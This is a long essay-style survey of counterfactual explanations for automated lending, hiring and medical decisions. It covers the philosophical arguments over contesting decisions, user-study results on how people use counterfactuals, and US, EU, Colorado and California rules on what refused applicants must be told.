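Many wrong decisions have nothing to do with forbidden features. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. Like the applicant with the missing account, she would discover the error if the counterfactual concerned the wrong entry. But such errors are more or less random, so the counterfactual may concern a different entry. It would be much easier for the bank to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

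A generally accurate model can also be wrong about a person whose file is correct. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that the prediction would be different if he were not vegan. Linking veganism to fatigue makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him by showing which part of the prediction to challenge. He still has to know enough about diet, anemia and his own illness to recognize it as evidence of a mistake, and the hospital might have given him a different counterfactual.

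Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that explanations like these can show that a decision was wrong. They consider a person who combines an explanation with a sensible expectation, such as that very similar people should get the same decision. They prove that even if the expectation is correct, a conflict between it and the counterfactual shows only that the model gets some case like hers wrong, not necessarily her own.

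Their counterexample can be put in terms of loans. Suppose each applicant has a rating from 0 to 100 that equals their true percentage chance of repaying, and the bank wants to lend to people with a chance of at least 50%. Its model is badly wrong and lends to people with ratings between 25 and 75. An applicant with a rating of 20 is refused and learns that 26 would have been enough. She is right that two such similar people should be treated alike and that the bank has made a mistake. But the bank was correct to refuse her, and its mistake is that it would lend to someone with a 26% chance of repaying.

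Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar conflict in the German credit records. One applicant had asked for 1,344, and the model would have accepted a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not normally help, so something is wrong with the model, but the error could be refusing the smaller request or accepting the larger one. The model was a decision tree they had let grow until it overfitted. It was right for 68% of the people in the test data, which is worse than approving everyone, since 70% were good risks. The example shows what can go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it does.

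Other explanation methods have similar limits. If LIME shows that a larger loan request counts in an applicant's favor, she can infer at most that some of the model's probabilities for similar cases are wrong, and its decisions in all those cases may still be right. Anchors, which finds a short rule under which the model almost always gives the same decision, can reveal a wrong decision in a similar case but can't show that hers is wrong.

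This result concerns accuracy, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical grounds such as discrimination, so it doesn't undermine Kenji's complaint. He objects that the employer would have treated him differently had he been white, and that objection stands whether the "correct" decision was to hire both candidates or neither. The result also doesn't rule out using counterfactuals to start a review, which is all that Huang and Grote require.

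Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence for overturning a decision on grounds of accuracy. One is proof that an entry in the file is wrong. If the applicant can prove that she has $32,000 in the bank, and the model approves her with that figure, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model.

Information that the model never considered can also help to overturn a wrong decision. A student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a professor would take them into account. The best possible decisions based on more information are provably wrong no more often, on average, than the best possible decisions based on less. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker has the extra information about everybody, and people who contest a refusal will submit only what helps them. A bank should still read what they submit, but it can't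 assume that applicants who submit nothing unfavorable have nothing unfavorable to report.

The remaining kind is predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 models that the data support equally well, and that 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that the chance of a wrong decision from a randomly chosen model is at least the smaller share, here 30%.

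This supports her less than it appears to. If refusal is correct, all the wrong models are ones that would have approved her, and the model that refused her was right. The 30% is the chance that the bank's way of building models gets her case wrong, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. But it does show that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to review her application.

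### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual will reliably help a person contest a decision. They propose letting her query the model a limited number of times. Behm, for example, could have asked whether a better test score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have. Freiesleben and colleagues also want to let people try a limited set of alternative inputs, and argue that EU data protection law may already give them this right.

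Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry about tools that let people flip through counterfactuals until they find one they like. That is a good objection to a company justifying its own decision this way. But a person looking for discrimination doesn't need a balanced picture of the model. If the decision depends on one forbidden factor, that is enough for a complaint, however many innocent counterfactuals she passes over.

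Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the bank answers only yes or no. The applicant can start with balances between $25,000 and $45,000, ask about the middle of the range, and halve the range after each answer. Eight questions give her the balance she needs to within $100, and another eight give her the salary she needs to within $1,000. Together, the answers reveal almost exactly where the bank's line lies. A limit of ten questions would stop her, but not two applicants who shared their answers. A limit protects complicated models much more. Huang and Grote add that answers can leak private information about other people, and that the methods for preventing this also require a limit.

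The danger of gaming depends on what people ask. Questions about race, sex or age give little help with either cheating or recourse, because people generally can't change these traits. Questions about corrected figures are fairly safe too if the bank answers them only when the applicant has documents to prove the correction. The risk comes from questions about things that people can change or fake. If applicants could find out how each answer on a personality test affected the result, later applicants would know what to answer. Huang and Grote point out that privileged people are usually better placed to exploit such knowledge, so openness could widen inequality.

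A limit also means that people have to choose their questions well. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life but not which part of it matters. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realized that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers, who know the law, the field and earlier cases, to help people decide what to ask. They accept that this makes counterfactual explanations cost much more than their supporters hoped.

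Case workers could also ease the conflict with secrecy. A case worker with a duty of confidentiality could run as many queries as a case needed and tell the applicant only what supported her complaint. Because the case worker would choose which counterfactuals the applicant hears, the bank should not employ the case worker.

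## Do people understand and act better when they are given counterfactuals?

Even if a lender chooses a counterfactual honestly, the applicant may misread it or follow it when a different change would have suited her better. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people use counterfactuals, mostly by paying participants to work through invented cases.

### Getting an internship at the second attempt

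*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three online experiments in which participants played career counselors. In each task, a company had turned a student down for a paid internship. The student was struggling to pay rent, so the counselor had to get them accepted as early as possible. The student's résumé rated four skills from zero to five stars. The counselor could choose up to four courses over the next three semesters. Each course added one star to one skill, but most ran only in some semesters. Participants earned a 5-cent bonus for a plan that worked in two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing if the company refused the student again.

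The company's model was a logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the four skills, so one star in the most important skill counted as much as four in the least important. Participants never saw the weights. In the first experiment, the company's feedback was either a counterfactual, which showed the nearest résumé it would have accepted, or a list of the three most important skills in order, much like the principal reasons in a US refusal letter. The second experiment compared the list with a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and the third compared it with two counterfactuals side by side.

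Upadhyay and colleagues also varied the timetable. The courses in the counterfactual sometimes fitted into two semesters, the shortest time in which any plan could work, and sometimes took three, although a different set of courses would have worked in two. The model had no information about the timetable, just as a bank's model has none about an applicant's childcare. The table gives the results for the 100, 100 and 102 participants who passed the attention checks. The semester figures cover only plans that worked.

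| Feedback | Students accepted | Semesters, advice fits timetable | Semesters, advice conflicts with timetable | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Experiment 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Experiment 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Experiment 2: ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
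| Experiment 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

A single counterfactual got no more students accepted than the list did. It was slightly faster when its courses fitted the timetable and much slower when they didn't (effect size 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). When the courses clashed with the timetable, about nine in ten successful plans based on a counterfactual took three semesters, while about half of those based on the list took two.

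Participants got clearly more students accepted with two counterfactuals than with the list (effect size 0.51). When only one counterfactual fitted the timetable, they usually picked it and needed fewer semesters than with the list (2.13 against 2.34). When neither fitted, almost every successful plan took three semesters. The bar chart was no improvement on the list, and some participants spent too many courses on the top skill after seeing how far ahead it was.

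So the best kind of feedback depends on how much time the student has. A student with no deadline would want the two counterfactuals, but one who will lose her apartment after two semesters would be better off with the list. Participants' comments suggest why. Most people who saw a counterfactual copied it, and some who saw two felt that they had to choose one of them. People who saw the list had to make their own plan and mentioned the student's deadline more often, and one of them wrote that the list felt "more like advice".

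Upadhyay and colleagues reasonably call the conflicting timetable the more realistic case, since no model can know everything that matters to a person. But they built the conflict into the task, so the experiments show that people can follow a counterfactual to a worse result, but not how often they would. The lists were also better than the ones lenders send, because they ranked the skills by the model's true weights, the student could improve every skill, and an extra star always helped. Cheon and colleagues found that lists built from SHAP or LIME scores often fail on these points, so a refused borrower with a typical letter would probably do worse than the counselors did. Nobody saw a counterfactual and a list together, which might have given people both a definite target and a way to depart from it.

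### "Because" and "if only"

Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who studies how people imagine alternatives to what happened, has argued that a counterfactual makes people think of two situations at once, the real one and the imagined one. "She was refused because her savings were low" makes them think only of the real one. A counterfactual therefore carries more information but takes more effort to process.

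Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual and causal explanations with 127 participants and an invented app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used weight, units drunk, time spent drinking, gender and whether the person had eaten. Participants first guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. The counterfactual group might also read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four, and the causal group that he was over it because he drank four. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new people without help.

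Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6% right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing would have given about 50%. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it comes to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The counterfactual explanations also contained a second number, on the other side of the app's threshold, which gave that group an advantage that has little to do with whether an explanation says "if" or "because".

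The ratings differed much more. On average, the counterfactual group rated its explanations 27.8 out of 40 for satisfaction, and the causal group 22.8. For trust, the averages were 26.2 and 20.2. These gaps are large, at 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations. But the control group, which got no explanation, gave 25.9 and 23.1, and neither score was significantly below the counterfactual group's. People seem to have disliked being told that John was over the limit because he drank four units, perhaps because they could already see that number in his file.

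Participants understood yes-or-no features better than numerical ones. Whichever explanation they had read, they improved between the phases on gender and on whether the person had eaten, but not on weight, units or time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may follow advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" more easily than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. However, the simpler wording leaves out how far the score has to rise.

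### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used the driving app again and added an app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The second app used the same cases but replaced the familiar labels with technical ones, so "units drunk" became "pH". Celar and Byrne also matched the wording of the two kinds of explanation more closely, using "if she had drunk more units" and "because she drank few units".

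In the first experiment, 177 participants rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's verdict on 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but the two groups predicted equally well. Familiarity with the subject mattered more than the form of the explanation. Participants got 66% of the driving cases right and 56% of the chemical cases, where chance was 50%. Most people know much less about credit scoring than about alcohol, so a refused borrower's situation is probably more like that of participants judging the chemical cases.

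In the second experiment, 173 other participants imagined that each new case was their own and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. The counterfactual group agreed with the app more often than the causal group did, but the kind of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The counterfactual group did better on cases the app classified as safe, while the causal group did better on those it classified as unsafe. Celar and Byrne think that an explanation works best when it names the bad outcome, as "she would have been over the limit" does for a safe case and "he was over the limit because" does for an unsafe one. If so, a causal explanation may suit a refusal. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals had made people more willing to drive, which would raise their score on safe cases and lower it on unsafe ones.

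The last two experiments, with 370 people, reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. When the subject was alcohol, participants noticed that something was wrong. They found the explanations unhelpful and agreed with the app only 42% to 43% of the time. When the subject was chemicals, participants agreed about half the time and rated the false explanations as more helpful than the alcohol group did. Counterfactuals were no better than causal explanations for either subject. Like the vegan patient with thalassemia, a person who wants to contest a decision has to know something about the subject to spot the mistake.

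### Learning to get a better result

Changing a system's decision is a different task from predicting it. Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, devised a game in which players feed a pack of aliens and try to make it grow. In each round, players choose a mixture of plants without knowing which plants matter. At intervals, some players see their past choices alongside choices that would have given a better result. These players did better than players who saw no explanations.

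Whether a counterfactual shows a better or a worse outcome makes a big difference to how much people improve. In *For Better or Worse* (2023), players saw either choices that would have made the pack larger, choices that would have made it smaller, a mixture of the two, or no counterfactuals. Those who saw only better choices improved most, and those who saw no counterfactuals improved least. Players who saw the mixture overtook those who saw only worse choices, but not those who saw only better ones. Yet the groups reported no significant difference in how they had experienced the game.

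*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used another version of the game to compare the closest counterfactual with a plausible one. Players learned more from the closest. Plausibility could hardly help them because they didn't know what a normal alien diet looks like. The result may not hold for salaries and debts, where people notice an absurd suggestion.

In 2009, Lim and colleagues ran an experiment using an abstract system with inputs called A, B and C. Kuhl and colleagues report that people who got "what-if" explanations did no better in it than people who got none, but Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, report that all four kinds of explanation in Lim's work beat having none. Warren and colleagues review another study, which used a simulated app for choosing insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules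 said they understood the app better than people without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

In all three internship experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other feedback to the ranked list, even when that was the bar chart, which never helped them. They liked seeing exact numbers, which they said made choosing courses easier. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that people rate the list lower because it makes them think. Explanations can also be useful without being satisfying. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions of a model's decisions without reliably making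 them more confident.

Much of the evidence for counterfactuals consists of ratings. In their review, Keane and colleagues found that people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with one, although designers usually aim for as few changes as possible. But a person might prefer three changes because they look thorough and then manage only one of them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were, but did not have to use them.

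People can also find a system easy to use without checking its advice. In *Show Me How* (2025), people could question a software agent about a counterfactual, and 28 of them (82.3%) completed the first task, taking two minutes on average. About 65% of the better-informed users looked at the charts to check the recommendation, compared with only about 29% of the novices, who are the most likely to need the advice.

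Experts don't always use counterfactuals either. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study in which judges assessing defendants before trial first misread the counterfactuals and then ignored them. In a study by Lee and Chew, clinicians and laypeople were less likely to accept a wrong AI assessment when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. Counterfactuals can therefore encourage checking in one task and copying in another, because a clinician can use them to test whether the AI's answer would change if something were different, while a counselor who reads "take these courses" already has a plan to copy.

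### Paid participants and real applicants

Keane and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 21 of 100 counterfactual methods on users, and that only seven of the 100 papers compared methods in a user study. They also judged many of the studies to be badly designed or too small. By 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues put the number of methods at over 350, and they describe their own work as the first user study of whether counterfactuals are the best explanation for people who want to reapply.

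The participants in these experiments had not been refused anything, and they could choose a calculus course for an imaginary student with one click, whereas an actual student would have to pass it. An actual student also knows her own timetable, rent and talents far better than a stranger does, and she has much more than 5 cents at stake, so she may be quicker to reject advice that doesn't suit her. Real applicants might copy advice more or less often than the counselors did, and we can't tell from these experiments which. The small differences in prediction accuracy between "if" and "because" seem less likely to matter outside the laboratory, where a person's success depends mostly on whether she can make the change.

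Other studies come closer in some respects. In *GAM Coach*, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked paid participants to pretend that a lender had rejected them and to choose a plan with an interactive tool. Participants preferred personalized plans to the default ones, but they did not have to carry one out. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes a simulation in which participants play small-business owners. They pay to apply for a loan and can pay again to try to improve their qualifications, which may not work.

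Some loan experiments cast participants as lenders. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants accept or reject loan requests, some of them with the help of three counterfactuals from DiCE. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, also had participants act as loan officers, but used real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations, which could show that it penalized non-white or female borrowers. Chan's result gives a reason to doubt that lenders will volunteer explanations, but neither study tested how a refused borrower would use one.

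Researchers have also begun to use AI models in place of human participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), 14 language models that can also process images rated how willing they would be to carry out plans for overturning a loan refusal. All of them tended to be less willing when the plan required larger changes, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.76. An earlier study found a moderate correlation in people. This agreement is a reasonable sign that the size of the changes captures some of what makes a plan unattractive, but models have no savings of their own to spend on carrying one out.

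*What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed people who had actually been rejected for jobs. They strongly wanted explanations, and many thought an employer owed them one in return for the work of applying. Some were disgusted by the idea of paying for one. The survey does not show what they would have done with an explanation.

None of these studies followed people refused by a real lender or employer to find out whether a counterfactual got them accepted later. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) noted that such a test was missing because researchers would have to create a realistic situation in which people feel unfairly treated in a decision about their own lives. A lender wouldn't have to create one, because it refuses people every day. Field experiments with real borrowers are possible. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019)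 ran one with people repaying student loans in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, though it concerned a credit score and not advice on how to reverse a refusal. A bank could send refused applicants a list of reasons, a counterfactual or both, chosen at random, and record who reapplied, who got the loan and who repaid it.

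## What does the law require a refused person to be told?

A bank can obey the law on explaining refusals and still not tell an applicant what would have changed its decision. US credit law requires the bank to give reasons. EU data protection law gives the applicant a right to an explanation, and a court may accept a counterfactual as that explanation but doesn't have to require one. The rules that Colorado and California will apply from 1 January 2027 also deal mostly with what went into a decision.

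### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. This applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

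A lender must give its main reasons for a refusal, and they must be specific. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a passing score. It must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The official commentary on the regulation gives a car's age as an example.

But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A bank that turned down the applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings could therefore write only "income". She would not learn from the letter whether her income was too low, or by how much.

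Regulation B doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give, though its commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, plus a fifth if one of the factors was the number of recent credit inquiries. An applicant with six problems, each enough for a refusal, could fix the four problems listed in her letter and still not get the loan.

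Under Regulation B, an applicant comes closest to getting counterfactual information when the lender doesn't simply refuse. The lender may make a counteroffer, such as $6,000 instead of $10,000, so she learns what terms she can get. If her application is incomplete, the lender can send her a list of what is missing and a deadline for supplying it. The lender doesn't have to do either and may instead refuse and give reasons.

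### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has twice explained how these duties apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. Lenders may not use a model if it is too opaque for them to give accurate reasons. A footnote added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation.

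The second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons beside boxes to tick. A lender may not tick the nearest box if its real reason isn't on the form. For example, if it cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would generally be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders that use complex models must still give specific principal reasons, because that duty comes from the law the circulars interpreted. The amendments to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination, not refusal notices. The withdrawal probably matters most for enforcement, because a lender that sends vague letters now has less reason to expect the CFPB to act against it.

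Even at their strictest, the two circulars required lenders only to give better reasons for a refusal. A lender could have complied fully with both without telling refused applicants what savings or income would have been enough.

### The European right to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data and, if a machine made the decision, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

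Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the GDPR's preamble and not binding by itself. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation. They proposed counterfactuals partly as something companies could provide without being legally required to, and without revealing how their models work.

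The Court of Justice of the European Union came to the opposite conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing any more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in her favor in 2019, but Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. She then sued the council.

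An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that the agency should disclose: the data about CK, the formula behind her score, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The agency should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate. With this information, CK could have worked out how a different age or address would have changed her score. She would still have needed to know the operator's cut-off, which wasn't on the expert's list.

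The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a company must explain its model even if it is complicated. Sending a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

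For credit profiling like CK's, the Court added that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation fits this description well. But the Court allowed this form of explanation without requiring it, so the Vienna court could still require another. The Court also didn't specify which variations the agency would have to mention, so the agency could choose one that suited it.

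The passage fits poorly with the Court's account of what the explanation is for. The Court held that the explanation's main purpose is to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it. It did not mention helping her get a better decision next time, a purpose counterfactuals serve better. If the agency had told CK that she would have got the contract at another address, she would have learned that her address counted, and might have had grounds for a complaint, but she would not have learned why the agency had sent her a good score when the assessment used against her was bad. The Court dealt with that discrepancy separately and required the agency to explain how it had reached the result it actually used.

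### Trade secrets and decisions made with human help

A company also can't refuse to explain a decision merely by calling its model a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice therefore ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The official or judge who weighs the interests has much the same role as the case workers whom Huang and Grote propose. But the process is slow, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after CK first won in Austria.

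The right under Article 15 covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so a bank whose staff properly review each refusal may fall outside it. The Court had already narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, an agency could say that it only calculated the score, while the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

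Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers cases where a person made the final decision. It applies to most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 doesn't mention what would have changed the decision.

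It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. It falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but the delay affects the part of the Act that contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

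Loan applicants have a more specific right under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. The directive does not require a counterfactual either.

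### Colorado drops reasons and then restores them

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to give the principal reasons for a decision that went against someone, but it never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new law covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits.

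When an automated system materially influences a refusal, the company must send the person a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to ask for the system's name and the types and sources of data it used. She can correct wrong data, though not a score or a prediction, and ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". The law doesn't list reasons among the things the company must tell her, but the employee who reviews the decision must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output.

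The legislature left the details of the notice to the attorney general, whose department published draft rules on 11 August that restore the requirement to give reasons (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Companies would have to give the principal reasons for a refusal, specifically and accurately, and a company that can't do so would break the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that an employer could not use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if the tool's vendor could not supply the principal reasons for each result.

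According to the draft's model answers, it is specific enough to tell a refused applicant that the company based its decision on her credit score and length of employment. If the company used a risk score, it must disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, but need not disclose what score would have been low enough. It must also disclose any factor that led to automatic denial, but it can do this by stating that her credit score of 580 was such a factor, without saying what score she needs. A more helpful model answer tells an applicant for a housing grant that her income is above the program's limit of $75,000.

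If a company refuses a person because information was missing, the draft requires it to list what it would need, such as five years of employment history and any current professional licenses. The company doesn't have to accept that information unless she asks for human review. For other refusals, the draft doesn't require the company to tell her what would help.

The draft refers only to "the automatic-denial factor", which is a weakness when more than one factor applies. In Arunkumar V's test, the public-housing family's assets and home each bar it from admission. A housing agency that mentioned only the assets could argue that it had disclosed the factor that led to the refusal. The final rules could prevent this by requiring agencies to disclose every factor that would have been enough by itself.

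### The October draft and its critics

The department revised its draft on 6 October and took comments until 26 October. The law requires final rules by 1 January 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

Crenshaw objects to how the October draft determines who gets a notice. The department presumes that a system influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a refused person can't find out what the reviewer would have done without the system. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company,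 which can keep records and is allowed to rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

The Chamber also opposes a provision that would let people obtain their final score or rank on request, partly because they might use that information to work out the model. Two applicants could deduce the salary-and-balance rule by comparing their scores, just as they could from two counterfactuals. Most modern credit models are far more complicated than that rule, so the risk from disclosing individual scores looks small.

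Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organizations told the department that companies could use some of the draft's provisions to evade responsibility. People who don't get a proper notice can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. They apply only to businesses above thresholds such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only to systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. On request, a business must disclose how the system processed the person's information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, it must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. Like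 Colorado, California doesn't require the business to tell a refused person what would have led to approval.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is covered | What the company must disclose | Must it show a way to a different outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | People whom a lender refuses credit | Specific principal reasons | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to significant decisions by a machine alone | On request, their data and how the system used it to reach the result | No, but a court may accept this as the explanation |
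| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who believe that a decision based on high-risk AI harmed them | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| EU consumer credit directive | Loan applicants whom a lender assesses by automated processing | On request, the assessment, its logic and its effect | No |
| Colorado law | People refused, or given worse terms, partly because of an automated system | The decision, the system's role, and how to get more information and use their rights | No |
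| Colorado draft rules of August 2026 | The same people | Also the principal reasons, any score and any automatic-denial factor | Only if information was missing |
| California regulations | People subject to significant decisions by larger businesses without real human involvement | On request, how the system processed their information, its output and its use | No |

In Colorado, a lender that sends a proper federal notice doesn't need to send a second one if the first also covers the person's rights under state law and how to get more information. For most loan refusals there, the notice will therefore still give the reasons that Regulation B requires.

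### Whether technical explanations are enough

A list of the top four SHAP scores probably satisfies Regulation B, which requires reasons that accurately reflect the factors the lender scored. LIME is a harder case because it only approximates the model, so the lender would need to show that the approximation is good. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which reasons to give. In Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulation, two comparison groups of successful applicants produced different top reasons for the same refusal, and a lender could defend either set. Often the applicant could not get the loan by changing any one of the listed factors, but that doesn't matter legally.

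A lender trying to be more helpful could get into trouble if it replaced its usual list of reasons with the features an applicant could change to get approved. Suppose a recent default was the main reason for the refusal, but she could make up for it by saving more. The new list would mention her savings and leave out the default. The commentary on Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason, so it would have to send both lists. In the EU, a court might accept the counterfactual by itself.

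I don't think a single counterfactual should be enough, at least when a person wants to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a counterfactual can expose a mistake in a similar case without exposing one in the person's own. The person also needs the data the company used, which the GDPR already entitles them to see. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already let people try out alternative inputs. The judgment in CK's case gives some support to this argument, because several trials would show how much a change in a person's data mattered better than one example could.

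Technical methods also explain only what the model did, which may be a small part of the decision. In one of Colorado's examples, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores. SHAP could explain the automated score perfectly, but the interviewers' scores may be why the candidate was rejected. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, commented on the October draft that companies should separate the factors behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes the comment.

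Thornhill also points out that naming a category of data doesn't give a reason. An applicant who reads that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer writes instead that it had a record of four months' relevant experience and required twelve, she can check whether the four is right and question whether the job needs twelve. If both figures are correct and nothing else rules her out, she also knows she needs another eight months.

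## Can a language model say what would have changed its own answer?

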